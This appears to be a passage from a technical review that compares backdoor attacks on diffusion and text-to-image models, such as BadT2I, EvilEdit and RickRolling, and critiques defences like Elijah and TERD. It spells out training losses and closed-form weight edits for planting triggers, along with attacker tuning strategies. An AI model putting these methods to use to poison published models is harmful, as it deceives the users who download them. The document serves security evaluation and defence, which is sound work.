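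The choice of trigger also affects the comparison. Chou and colleagues varied the size of BadDiffusion's grey box with the hat as the target, apparently at a 5 per cent poison rate. The MSE was 0.013 for a box of 18 by 18 pixels, 0.160 for 14 by 14 and 0.233 for 4 by 4, which is almost complete failure. Comparing an attack that uses a small box with one that uses a full-image Hello Kitty therefore tests the triggers as much as the attacks. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff can both use a patch, so an evaluator could give them the same one and report TrojDiff's weaker noise inside the patch as part of its method.

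The experiment should vary both poison rate and training length. Testing rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent and saving the model at regular intervals would show how many poisoned samples each attack needs and how much the poisoning worsens FID. The report should state whether poisoned samples replace clean ones or are added to them. Each setting needs at least three separately trained models, especially at the low rates, where results change fastest.

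To compare samplers, the evaluator should run BadDiffusion and both versions of VillanDiffusion ($\zeta=0$ and $\zeta=1$) with each of DDPM, DDIM and one faster ODE sampler. TrojDiff should be run with both its altered sampler and the ordinary one, because only the result from the ordinary sampler applies to an attacker who can't change the user's code. The evaluator must also report whether the sampler clips its estimate of the finished image to the range from -1 to 1 at every step. In one of Chou and colleagues' tests at a 10 per cent poison rate, clipping alone raised BadDiffusion's MSE from 0.0026 to 0.053, half the MSE of a model with no backdoor.

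## Comparing text-triggered attacks on Stable Diffusion

Text-triggered attacks on Stable Diffusion tamper with different parts of the model, which affects how often the target appears, how much of the user's prompt the image still reflects and the resources the attack requires. The attacks are hard to rank because some are designed to replace the whole picture and others only one object in it.

### What each attack changes

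RickRolling retrains only the text encoder. The attacker makes two copies of the encoder, keeps one ($\tau$) fixed and trains the other ($\tau_\theta$). In the form that *Tuning Just Enough* uses, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\cos\big(\tau_\theta(p),\tau(p)\big)-\beta\,\mathbb E\cos\big(\tau_\theta(p\oplus s),\tau(p^*)\big).$$

The first term keeps the vectors of an ordinary prompt $p$ where they were. The second, weighted by $\beta$ (0.9 by default), pulls the vectors of the triggered prompt $p\oplus s$ towards those of the attacker's prompt $p^*$. This training needs captions but no images, and it doesn't change the denoising network.

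BadT2I leaves the text encoder alone and trains the denoising network, using a frozen clean copy as a guide. To turn dogs into cats, it minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,t,\tau(p_{\text{dog}}\oplus s)\big)-\epsilon_{\text{clean}}\big(x_t,t,\tau(p_{\text{cat}})\big)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the same caption with "cat" in place of "dog". Given the trigger and a dog, the trained network has to predict the noise that the clean network predicts for a cat. Another term makes the two networks agree on ordinary prompts. For an image patch, the attacker trains on pictures that already carry the patch.

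In a personalisation attack, the attacker uses Textual Inversion or DreamBooth to link a few pictures of the target to a trigger phrase such as "beautiful car". Only the DreamBooth version changes the denoising network.

EvilEdit rewrites the cross-attention layers without any training. Each layer multiplies the text vectors by two matrices. One gives the keys, which determine how well each word matches a position in the image, and the other gives the values, which carry the word's content to that position. EvilEdit changes both matrices so that the trigger produces the keys and values that previously belonged to the target. For one matrix $W$, trigger vector $c_s$ and target vector $c^*$, a simplified version of the problem is to find the $W'$ that minimises

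$$\|W'c_s-Wc^*\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|^2 .$$

The second part penalises large changes. This problem has an exact solution,

$$W'=W+\frac{W(c^*-c_s)\,c_s^{\top}}{\|c_s\|^2+\lambda},$$

which a computer can work out in one step. The formula also shows a side effect. Any other text vector $c$ moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to $c_s\cdot c$, so a word that resembles the trigger gets part of the backdoor. That could be why "pretty neko" activated an EvilEdit backdoor for "beautiful cat" in *PEPPER*.

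In BiBadDiff, the attacker controls only the training data. The attacker stamps a pattern on some of the training images and gives them captions that name the wrong class, and the victim trains on them with the ordinary loss. VillanDiffusion's text version adds small adapter weights to the denoising network and trains them to draw one fixed image when the caption contains the trigger. It therefore doesn't belong in a ranking by attack success rate and preservation rate.

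### Replacing a dog with a cat

Lin and colleagues tested object replacement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with captions about dogs, and GPT-4o judged the images. These are the results for three of the attacks:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.25% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.19% |

RickRolling's preservation rate is low largely by design. Lin and colleagues ran its target prompt attack, which replaces the whole prompt, in this case with "A photo of a cat". If the user asked for three dogs on a beach, no information about the beach reaches the network. The 5.5 per cent mostly reflects how often a random photo of a cat contains something from the caption, plus the few cases in which the backdoor failed.

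An attack on the text encoder can preserve the rest of the scene. *Tuning Just Enough* trained RickRolling with target prompts that differed from the user's prompt only in the object. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time, and the images had a CLIP score of 24.20 against the full target prompt. The clean model scored 24.17, apparently when given the target prompt directly. The test prompts were short, like "a dog on the sofa", so losing the sofa should have lowered the score noticeably. This is weaker evidence than a preservation rate would be, but it suggests that RickRolling could do much better in the benchmark's own test with a different target prompt.

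EvilEdit and BadT2I have a harder task because the rest of the prompt still reaches the denoising network. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also mixes information between words, so the vectors for later words in the caption contain some information about "dog". Changing how the network treats the trigger doesn't remove this information, which still makes the picture more like a dog. RickRolling's target prompt attack removes it along with the rest of the original prompt. This is probably much of the reason no attack in the table leads on both measures.

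An attacker who wants only the animal changed needs images that pass both tests. If each image keeps either all or none of the other content, at least 46 per cent of EvilEdit's images pass both, compared with at most 5.5 per cent of RickRolling's and at most 40.3 per cent of BadT2I's, which is BadT2I's entire success rate. EvilEdit therefore outperforms both attacks even if its two scores overlap as little as possible. The DreamBooth attack, with a success rate of 51.3 per cent, could match EvilEdit only if nearly all of its cats appeared in intact scenes, which seems unlikely because its model gets only 71 per cent of the details right in ordinary prompts.

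The ranking still depends on the judge, since the DreamBooth attack has a higher success rate than EvilEdit when measured with an ImageNet classifier. It may depend even more on the prompts. *Tuning Just Enough* reports a success rate of 100 per cent for EvilEdit on the same version of Stable Diffusion, 39 points above the benchmark's figure. That study used short prompts and a classifier trained to recognise the target object. A short prompt has fewer other words that can carry information about the dog, so at least part of the gap could reflect a real difference in attack success.

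### Are targets that fit the prompt easier?

Targets that don't conflict with the prompt, such as a patch in the corner, may be easier to plant than targets that do, such as a cat in place of a dog. Results for BadT2I seem to confirm this. Lin and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.6 per cent for its patch and 40.3 per cent for its replaced object. The patch version also preserved more of the prompt, at 89.69 per cent.

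BiBadDiff also uses a patch as its target, but it did far worse, with a success rate of 34.1 per cent and a preservation rate of 25.72 per cent. The reason may have little to do with the backdoor. AlphaNeural's copy of the project's model card gives this model a clean accuracy of only 19.48 per cent, compared with 84.51 per cent for the BadT2I patch model. Its FID was 105.2, while most of the other attacks score below 20. So the model could no longer reliably generate what ordinary captions described. If the training captions were as short as the templates in the original tests, the model may have lost the ability to follow longer ones. Fine-tuning a clean model on the same images with correct captions would show whether the mislabelling or the fine-tuning itself caused the damage.

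Style is a better test of the idea. A black and white photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog, so adding a style should be about as easy as adding a patch. But in Zhai and colleagues' own tests of BadT2I, adding a style succeeded about as often as replacing an object. The separate classifiers limit what one can conclude, but there's no sign that avoiding conflict helped.

*Tuning Just Enough* reports that RickRolling's success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are 98.00 per cent for replacing the whole prompt, 99.00 per cent for replacing an object and 98.08 per cent for adding a style. These results also do not support the idea that attacks succeed less often when they conflict with the prompt, since replacing the whole prompt conflicts with it most. Text-encoder attacks avoid the conflict because they replace the conflicting vectors before the denoising network receives them.

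BadT2I's patch seems easy to learn because it consists of the same pixels in the same place every time. The network can learn it as a fixed addition, whereas a cat or a watercolour looks different in every scene. A test could compare a patch that always sits in the same corner with one that moves around. Neither would conflict with the prompt, so a lower success rate for the moving patch would suggest that consistency makes a patch easier to learn.

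### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0

Lin and colleagues repeated their tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and most success rates fell. The table shows two of the attacks, with the result for version 1.5 first.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Preservation rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% → 83.7% | 5.5% → 8.53% | 83.41% → 85.19% |
| BadT2I, patch | 99.6% → 67.7% | 89.69% → 67.09% | 84.51% → 90.85% |

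RickRolling's preservation rate rose because the attack failed more often, on 16.3 per cent of images. If those images were all ordinary pictures that kept about 85 per cent of the prompt's content, the preservation rate would have been about 14 per cent. It was 8.53 per cent, so at most 10 per cent of images could have been ordinary pictures. On that estimate, at least 6 per cent of images neither showed a cat nor followed the prompt. An evaluator should look at those separately, because a user would notice that something was wrong and the attacker would gain nothing.

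The BadT2I row is doubtful. In the preprint's table, the Textual Inversion attack has the same two scores on version 2.0, a success rate of 67.7 per cent and a preservation rate of 67.09 per cent. Two unrelated attacks with different targets are unlikely to match exactly on both measures, so at least one row probably contains a copying error.

The scores suggest that the BadT2I row is wrong, rather than the Textual Inversion row. On version 1.5, BadT2I's patch attack preserved slightly more of the prompt than the clean accuracy would suggest, as expected from a small patch. On version 2.0, its preservation rate is 24 points below the clean accuracy, but a patch in one corner shouldn't remove a quarter of the scene. AlphaNeural's copy of the model card repeats the two scores for BadT2I, which might suggest that the Textual Inversion row is the wrong one, but the card could have copied a mistake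 from the paper.

The card lists GPT-4o's evaluation logs for each method, so recounting the answers could settle the matter. The table in the NeurIPS version, which is the one to cite, may also correct one of the rows. Until then, the patch attack's 32-point drop is weak evidence that version 2.0 resists backdoors.

RickRolling's 13-point fall is more credible, but the cause isn't clear. Version 2.0 has a different, larger text encoder, and a learning rate or number of steps that suited the old encoder may be wrong for the new one. An attacker would adjust the settings until the backdoor worked, so a fair test of whether a model is harder to attack should tune each attack equally on both versions and report both the best result and the result with default settings.

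### SDXL

SDXL has two text encoders and a much larger denoising network than Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) tested object replacement on both models with one target. The paper's own attack, MELT, uses RickRolling's loss but trains small adapters instead of the full encoders.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 99% | 98% |
| MELT | 100% | 100% |
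| EvilEdit | 100% | 46% |
| Personalisation attack | 92% | 6% |

Attacks on the text encoders carry over almost unchanged, while the two that alter the denoising network mostly fail. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even with 100 images per test, the 95 per cent interval for EvilEdit on SDXL would be about 37 to 56 per cent.

However, the paper's description of the failing attacks has a problem. It lists 19.3 million changed weights for EvilEdit and 860 million for the personalisation attack on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The larger figure is the size of the whole U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SDXL's is about three times as big. If the counts for SDXL are right, EvilEdit left most of the cross-attention weights untouched, which could easily explain a success rate of 46 per cent. If the counts were copied from the smaller model, the table doesn't show how much of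 SDXL the attacks changed. Either way, the baselines that the new attack beats may not have been properly adapted to SDXL.

SemBD, from *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had a 100 per cent success rate on SDXL, which also suggests that the model's cross-attention layers are vulnerable. It changes the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, but trains them gradually instead of solving for them in one step. The tests aren't equivalent, since SemBD replaces the whole scene and EvilEdit had to swap a single object. Still, the 46 per cent shouldn't be taken as a limit on what cross-attention attacks can do to SDXL.

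*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* claims that its attack works on several text-to-image models without a redesign for each. Supporting this claim would require a separate success rate for each model rather than one pooled over all of them. The prompts and judge would also need to be the same for every model, because EvilEdit's score differed by 39 points between the benchmark's test and the one in *Tuning Just Enough*, even though the model was the same.

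### The three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three text encoders. CLIP-L and CLIP-G are versions of CLIP, and T5-XXL comes from a large language model. If an attacker alters only one encoder, the other two still encode the user's prompt cleanly. *Tuning Just Enough* trained a backdoored version of each encoder separately, then tried every combination of clean and backdoored encoders to find the smallest set that worked as well as altering all three.

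| Target | Smallest set that works | Success rate | With adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 99% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% |

When the attack targeted the whole prompt, altering the two CLIP encoders succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, because T5-XXL still encoded the original scene. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only one text encoder, so an attack on it does not face this obstacle. The additional encoders give little protection, though, since an attacker who publishes the full model can alter all three.

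The result for objects is surprising because CLIP-L and T5-XXL are clean and should still encode a dog, yet the target appeared every time. The choice of trigger may explain this. The attack replaces a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, and in the object test the altered word is always "dog". A clean encoder may not recognise the altered word, in which case the two clean encoders do little to prevent the target from appearing. In the tests of whole prompts and styles, the altered letter was in a randomly chosen word, so the clean encoders could usually still recognise the rest of the caption.

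The comparison between target types is therefore also a comparison between trigger positions. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could give the altered prompts to a clean Stable Diffusion 3 and count how often it still generates a dog, then repeat the attack with the trigger in another word. The judge also checks only for the new object, so an image with both a cat and a dog would count as a success, even though this is the kind of failure one would expect when the encoders' outputs conflict.

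The action test changes "pointing" to "holding", "touching" or "kissing" in prompts such as "a boy pointing at a dog". Its success rate stayed at 76 per cent even with all three encoders altered. *Tuning Just Enough* interprets this as evidence that actions are harder to manipulate. But the triggered images matched the target text as well as the clean model's did, with CLIP scores of 23.19 and 23.18. Perhaps Stable Diffusion 3 draws such actions correctly only about three-quarters of the time, or the judge recognises only that many. If so, 76 per cent is the ceiling and the backdoor works almost perfectly. The CLIP scores don't prove this, because CLIP is weak at telling who is doing what to whom. A better test would be to ask the judge the same question about the clean model's images for "a boy touching a dog".

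It is unclear how far these results extend to other recent models. *Tuning Just Enough* reports that an attack called TWIST made FLUX generate cats instead of dogs by altering only T5-XXL, one of the model's two text encoders. On Stable Diffusion 3, altering CLIP-G alone was enough. Which encoder matters seems to depend on how the image model was trained to use it, and an evaluator can't infer this from a list of the model's components. Attacks on the denoising network face a bigger obstacle because Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image in shared attention layers. EvilEdit's method would need changes before anyone could test it there.

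### What the attacks cost

Lin and colleagues' timings run from seconds for EvilEdit to hours for BadT2I. The attacks also need very different amounts of data.

| Attack | Weights changed in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion attack | 768 numbers for a one-word trigger | A few images |
| MELT | 1.74 million | Captions |
| EvilEdit | 19.3 million | None |
| RickRolling | 123 million | Captions |
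| DreamBooth attack | 860 million | A few images |
| BadT2I | 860 million | Images with captions |

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how long an attack takes. EvilEdit changes eleven times as many weights as MELT, but it calculates them directly, while MELT needs many rounds of training. On Stable Diffusion 3, MELT's adapters amount to at most 0.2 per cent of the encoders' 5.6 billion weights. This saves memory and keeps the published file small, but it doesn't cut the computation to 0.2 per cent, because every training step still runs the text through the full encoder.

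In BiBadDiff, the victim trains the model and the attacker only has to get enough poisoned images into the dataset, so the relevant measure of the attacker's effort is the number of images. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* claims to need only ten poisoned samples. That would matter most for this kind of attack, if the claim holds when the victim mixes the samples into a large dataset and chooses the training settings.

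An average success rate can understate the risk from fast attacks, because someone who can plant a backdoor in seconds can try a hundred combinations of trigger wording and settings, test each one and publish the best. EvilEdit's 61.1 per cent comes from one combination that nobody selected for its success, so a patient attacker would probably do better. An evaluator can run the same search overnight, report the whole range of results and retest the best combination on new prompts so that luck doesn't inflate its score. BadT2I takes too long for a search of that size, but training three or four separate models would at least show how much its 40.3 per cent varies from run to run.

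## Testing the detection and removal of noise triggers

A defender who suspects a downloaded model usually has its weights but knows neither the trigger nor the target. Most defences against noise triggers therefore start with trigger inversion, then use the recovered pattern to decide whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, remove it. Developers often report accuracies near 100 per cent for their own defences, but other researchers have measured much lower accuracies for them.

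### How Elijah recovers a trigger

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, presented the first such defence for diffusion models. Three of them had also developed BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. Their method relies on the shift that a trigger causes in the noise. Adding a trigger $\delta$ to the starting noise moves its mean from zero to $\delta$. The model has to remove that shift as it denoises, so its output on triggered noise should contain a multiple of $\delta$. An and colleagues search for a pattern $\hat\delta$ with this property, using only step $T$, where denoising begins:

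$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}(\hat\delta)=\Big\|\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\hat\delta,\,T)\big]-\lambda\hat\delta\,\Big\| .$$

Averaging over many noise samples cancels the noise in the output and leaves the part that comes from the pattern. $\lambda$ is the share of the pattern that the output should contain. The search starts from a random pattern and adjusts it by gradient descent, for 100 rounds with DDPM models. It doesn't require any images or running the sampler.

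An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on a subset of their models and chose 0.5 because it gave the best detection. This matches the theoretical value for BadDiffusion, since the correction that its network learns for DDPM sampling is about 0.50 at step $T$. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticises 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The 0 is correct because TrojDiff's network predicts only the noise, but the 1 appears to be a mistake, since the formula in *TERD*'s own table also gives 0.50.

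The choice of 0.5 may also be wrong for some VillanDiffusion models. When the attacker trains for DDIM and similar samplers, the correct value at step $T$ is about 1, so the backdoored network outputs $\epsilon+\delta$, which is its entire input. An ideal clean network would do the same, because the input at step $T$ is nearly all noise, so the two networks could not be told apart at that step. Real networks can behave differently on patterns they have never seen, and An and colleagues detected all of their VillanDiffusion models with such samplers. Still, a single $\lambda$ may not suit every attack. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), which presents a newer attack, reports that Elijah generally recovered the clearest triggers from its models with $\lambda=1$.

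### From a recovered pattern to a verdict

Inversion returns a pattern for every model, including clean ones. To tell them apart, An and colleagues add the pattern to 16 samples of noise, generate the images and calculate two features. One is the average distance between pairs of images, which they call the uniformity score:

$$S=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

Despite the name, a low score means the images are alike. The other feature, total variance loss, measures how noisy the images are. If the pattern activates a backdoor with a fixed target image, all 16 outputs should be near-copies of that image, and both features should be low. In a clean model, the pattern should produce varied or noisy images.

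The decision rule depends on which other models the defender has. If some are known to be backdoored, the defender can use the two features to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. If all are clean, the defender sets a threshold for one of the features so that, for example, 5 per cent of the clean models fall below it. Any suspect model below the threshold counts as backdoored.

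Both rules can misclassify a model when its images aren't what the rules expect. Mo and colleagues point out that a TrojDiff backdoor can have varied targets. A backdoored model that generates a different horse each time would have a high uniformity score. A clean model could also look backdoored if a recovered pattern made it produce black images, as the UIBDiffusion trigger did, because both features would then be near zero.

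### Counting models instead of images

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks, 13 samplers and three types of diffusion model. The table shows detection accuracy with the random forest, followed by the relative changes in attack success rate, SSIM and FID after they removed the backdoor.

| Attack | Model or sampler, dataset | Accuracy | ASR | SSIM | FID |
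|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | −99% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −100% | −96% | +4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −100% | −96% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −96% | −90% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | −99% | −31% |
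| VillanDiffusion | ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | −100% | +17% |

Detection accuracy is counted per model. Ten thousand images from one suspect model provide plenty of evidence about that model but almost none about how often the detector is wrong about others. If a detector caught all 296 backdoored models, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would still include miss rates of up to 1.3 per cent. The evidence for any single attack is weaker. The exact detection accuracy for TrojDiff is 98.36 per cent, which matches 60 correct verdicts out of 61 and gives an interval of 91 to 99.7 per cent.

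There is even less evidence on false alarms. An and colleagues kept about 30 clean models, 20 per cent of the total, for testing. With no false alarms among 30 models, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per cent. If a platform screened 1,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors, and the false alarm rate was 5 per cent, it would flag about 50 clean models and at most 10 backdoored ones. At least five in six alarms would then be false.

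These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but many backdoored models share starting weights, a trigger or a target. An and colleagues list 11 ODE samplers separately for VillanDiffusion, and eight of them have identical results, including a 15 per cent rise in FID. Inversion doesn't use the sampler, and one VillanDiffusion model can work with many ODE samplers. If those eight results come from the same weights, they amount to little more than one detection.

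An and colleagues sensibly trained the random forest without examples of the attack under test. However, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion can be the same attack with different settings, so training on one makes the other easier to detect. The accuracy would also be too optimistic if the final test included the models used to choose $\lambda$.

### Removing the backdoor

To remove a backdoor, An and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model with a frozen copy of it as a reference. With $\theta$ for the model under repair and $f$ for the frozen copy, the loss is

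$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_\epsilon\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\hat\delta)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\|+\mathbb E_\epsilon\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\|+\mathcal L_{\text{clean}} .$$

The first term trains the model to respond to triggered noise as if the pattern weren't there. The second keeps the model's response to ordinary noise unchanged, and $\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual diffusion loss on clean images. The clean images can be 10 per cent of the original training data, or the defender can generate them with the suspect model. Both options worked about equally well.

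The method needs all three terms of its loss. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the attack success rate close to 100 per cent, whereas the full loss reduced it to zero within five epochs. Without the clean loss, the other two terms disabled the attacker's trigger after 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran the inversion again, they found a different pattern that still produced the target, so testing only the original trigger would have missed the remaining backdoor.

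Elijah's average FID rises by only 3 per cent, but the rise is 8.5 per cent without the latent diffusion result, where FID fell by 31 per cent. An and colleagues used 2,048 images for each FID and argue that this is enough to show a trend. However, small samples inflate both scores, which makes a relative change look smaller. If the true FID rose from 10 to 15 and the small sample added 15 to each score, the rise would appear to be 20 per cent instead of 50.

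*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) combines inversion with pruning. It searches for a pattern that makes a model's outputs less diverse, then deletes the channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature) that respond to the pattern. Further training restores image quality. According to the paper, such pruning can completely eliminate the backdoor.

A success rate of zero doesn't show that the model is still usable. Zhang and colleagues tested a different pruning method, adversarial neuron pruning, on merged models. It eliminated every target, but the average FID was 243.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.2 for their own defence. On CelebA-HQ, the averages were 418.0 and 166.2. A model this damaged can hardly generate any image, including the target. Their results also suggest averaging the weights of two models as a simple baseline for removal. This alone brought the success rate to zero in 10 of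 their 14 cases, but it requires a second compatible model.

### Why BackdoorDM's removal results are hard to read

Lin and colleagues ran Elijah's removal procedure on four attacks in their benchmark. They report the changes in MSE and FID, and adding these to the attacks' original scores gives the values after repair.

| Attack | MSE before | Change | MSE after | FID before | Change | FID after |
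|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | +0.34 | 0.36 | 18.21 | +0.36 | 18.57 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | +0.13 | 0.16 | 13.50 | +1.53 | 15.03 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | +0.04 | 0.11 | 19.71 | +11.65 | 31.36 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.00 | 0.095 | 58.19 | −39.26 | 18.93 |

They conclude that the defence has limited effect. But it seems to have worked completely for BadDiffusion, whose score reached 0.36, the value that indicates total failure of the backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' tests with a cat target. By the same standard, the defence raised the score by only about 39 per cent of the possible increase for VillanDiffusion and 14 per cent for TrojDiff.

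But that failure score probably comes from black images, and a well-repaired model should turn triggered noise into ordinary pictures, which can be much closer to the target. With Han and colleagues' hat target, ordinary pictures scored 0.106 and black ones 0.241. If the same ratio held for the cat, ordinary pictures would score about 0.16, which is VillanDiffusion's score after repair. The ratio could easily differ for another target, so this doesn't prove that the repair succeeded, but it shows that the rise of 0.13 could mean either a partial failure or a complete success. Reporting SSIM or a success rate as well would help to tell which.

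For TrojDiff, the small rise in MSE is harder to explain. An and colleagues reported that their method removed the backdoor completely and raised FID by only 4 per cent, whereas Lin and colleagues' figures imply a rise of 59 per cent. Elijah's loss doesn't match the way TrojDiff trains its network, so the inversion may have found a poor trigger. The benchmark's TrojDiff backdoor also had an unexplained MSE of 0.07 from the start. Testing the repair on one of the original TrojDiff models would show which of these problems matters more.

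InviBackdoor has the most worrying result. Its MSE didn't change, while its FID improved by 39 points, probably because the repair includes training on clean images. Someone who checked only image quality would consider the repair a great success, even though the backdoor still works if it worked before. But with an initial MSE of 0.095, the backdoor may have worked poorly from the start, and only a clean model's score on the same triggered noise would show how poorly.

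### How TERD inverts and tests a trigger

Mo and colleagues' method, TERD, avoids having to choose $\lambda$. They add the same candidate pattern to two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and subtract each sample from the network's output. In a backdoored model, what remains is an unknown multiple of the trigger. It is the same in both cases, so it cancels when they compare the two:

$$\mathcal L=\Big\|\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1,\hat\delta),t)-\epsilon_1\big]-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2,\hat\delta),t)-\epsilon_2\big]\Big\|-\mu\|\hat\delta\| .$$

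The last term, weighted by $\mu$, rewards larger patterns to keep the search from settling on a pattern of zeros.

The noisy image $x_t$ also depends on the target, which the defender doesn't know. Near step $T$ this hardly matters because little of the target remains in $x_t$. Mo and colleagues prove that the effect of using the wrong image never grows as $t$ increases. The first stage of their inversion therefore uses random noise in place of the target and considers only steps near $T$. The second stage generates an image from the estimated trigger, using a sampler with few steps, and uses that image as the target to refine the estimate. If the first estimate doesn't activate the backdoor, the second stage uses the wrong image as the target.

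TERD uses the recovered trigger in two tests. The input test checks whether a noise sample looks more like ordinary noise or like noise shifted by the trigger. The model test measures how far apart these two distributions are, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If both have unit variance, the divergence is $\tfrac12\|\hat\delta\|^2$. The pattern recovered from a clean model tends to be almost zero, so a defender can invert several clean models and set a threshold from the results.

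Mo and colleagues claim true positive and true negative rates of 100 per cent for TERD, so it detects every backdoor and raises no false alarms. Lin and colleagues also measured 100 per cent on both for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, but they ran only the input test, which is easy once the defender has a good estimate of the trigger. In the earlier example, where the trigger raises 300 values by 0.5, triggered noise lies 8.7 standard deviations from ordinary noise along the trigger's direction, and a cut-off halfway between them is wrong less than once in 100,000 samples. Even a recovered pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the real trigger would give an error rate of about 1.5 per cent.

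Triggers are much easier to detect when the defender knows the pattern. The same trigger shifts the mean of a CIFAR-10 input's 3,072 values by only 2.7 standard deviations and the sum of their squares by about one, so general checks of the noise would miss many triggered inputs. DisDet (Sui et al., 2024) also screens inputs by comparing noise distributions. Truong and Le object that it assumes the defender already has a set of candidate triggers, which is unrealistic for an unknown attack. Input tests are also little help to a service that draws all of its own noise.

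### PureDiffusion's comparison of the detectors

Truong and Le's own defence, PureDiffusion, extends Elijah's loss from one denoising step to the first 50:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDS}}=\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^*,t)-\lambda_t\hat\delta\big\|^2 .$$

Each step needs its own $\lambda_t$. A defender with full access to the model can calculate these values from the attack's formulas, but has to guess the attack or try several. For a defender without that access, Truong and Le suggest planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and measuring $\lambda_t$ there. It is unclear how someone who can't see a model's weights would make and train such a copy. The measured values could also be wrong if the simulated attack differs from the real one.

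A second loss, similar to TERD's comparison of two noise samples, then refines the pattern. In one test, triggers recovered with the first loss alone activated the backdoor in 92.8 per cent of attempts but were a distance of 29.8 from the real trigger. Adding the second loss cut the distance to 18.3 but raised the success rate only to 93.1 per cent. So a recovered pattern can work without closely resembling the attacker's. In nearly half of Truong and Le's cases, the recovered pattern worked better than the original trigger.

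PureDiffusion flags a model if images from ordinary noise are on average at least five times as far apart as images from noise with the recovered pattern. It also flags a model if the pattern's KL divergence exceeds a threshold set on clean models.

Truong and Le compared the three defences on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The default triggers include boxes and a small stop sign from the original attacks, while the difficult ones include warning signs and a large stop sign. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models that the defence detected, then the share of clean models that it identified as clean.

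| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 89.1% / 46.8% | 96.2% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0% / 50.1% | 11.7% / 100% | 92.6% / 100% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 43.2% / 87.2% | 92.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9% / 82.8% | 65.5% / 100% | 98.3% / 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 11.5% / 60.1% | 88.9% / 96.1% | 100% / 100% |
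| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2% / 68.5% | 5.8% / 86.2% | 76.2% / 95.7% |

In Truong and Le's tests, Elijah performed far worse than in its own paper, even with default triggers. For VillanDiffusion, it flagged 11.5 per cent of the backdoored models and about 40 per cent of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. They say they kept the original settings, but a threshold that didn't suit their models could still explain part of the gap.

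The results for TERD are easier to believe because it did well on the default triggers in the same test. With BadDiffusion, changing the triggers reduced its detection rate from 96.2 to 11.7 per cent. It rarely flagged clean models, so testing it only on clean models and default triggers would not have revealed this weakness. However, Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves.

Some of the reported figures don't fit the description of the experiment. A single test on 100 clean models can produce only whole percentages, yet one of Elijah's rates is 50.11 per cent. The rates may be averages over several runs, but repeating a test on the same models doesn't increase the number of models tested.

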